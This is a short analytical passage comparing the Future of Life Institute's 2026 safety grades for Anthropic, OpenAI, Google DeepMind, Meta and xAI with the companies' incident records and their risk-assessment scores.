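The Future of Life Institute grades companies' practices more directly, and its 2026 grades match only part of the incident record. On a scale from 0 to 4.3, its panel gave Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. These scores are closer to how well the companies responded to their best-known failures, where xAI and Meta did poorly, than to the raw incident counts, which OpenAI leads, or the rough rates per user, on which Claude looks worst. But some of that agreement is circular, because the 2026 edition added an indicator for major safety incidents, and reviewers cited Grok's sexualised images, the Raine case and the New Mexico verdict against Meta in explaining their grades for current harms. The separate grade for risk assessment is a fairer check, since its six indicators concern testing and similar precautions,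 not incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ there, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Those three therefore still lead the other two when the incident indicator is left out, although the reviewers presumably knew about the scandals anyway. The institute also admits that it can't always tell poor practice from secrecy, and xAI was the only one of the five that didn't answer its survey.
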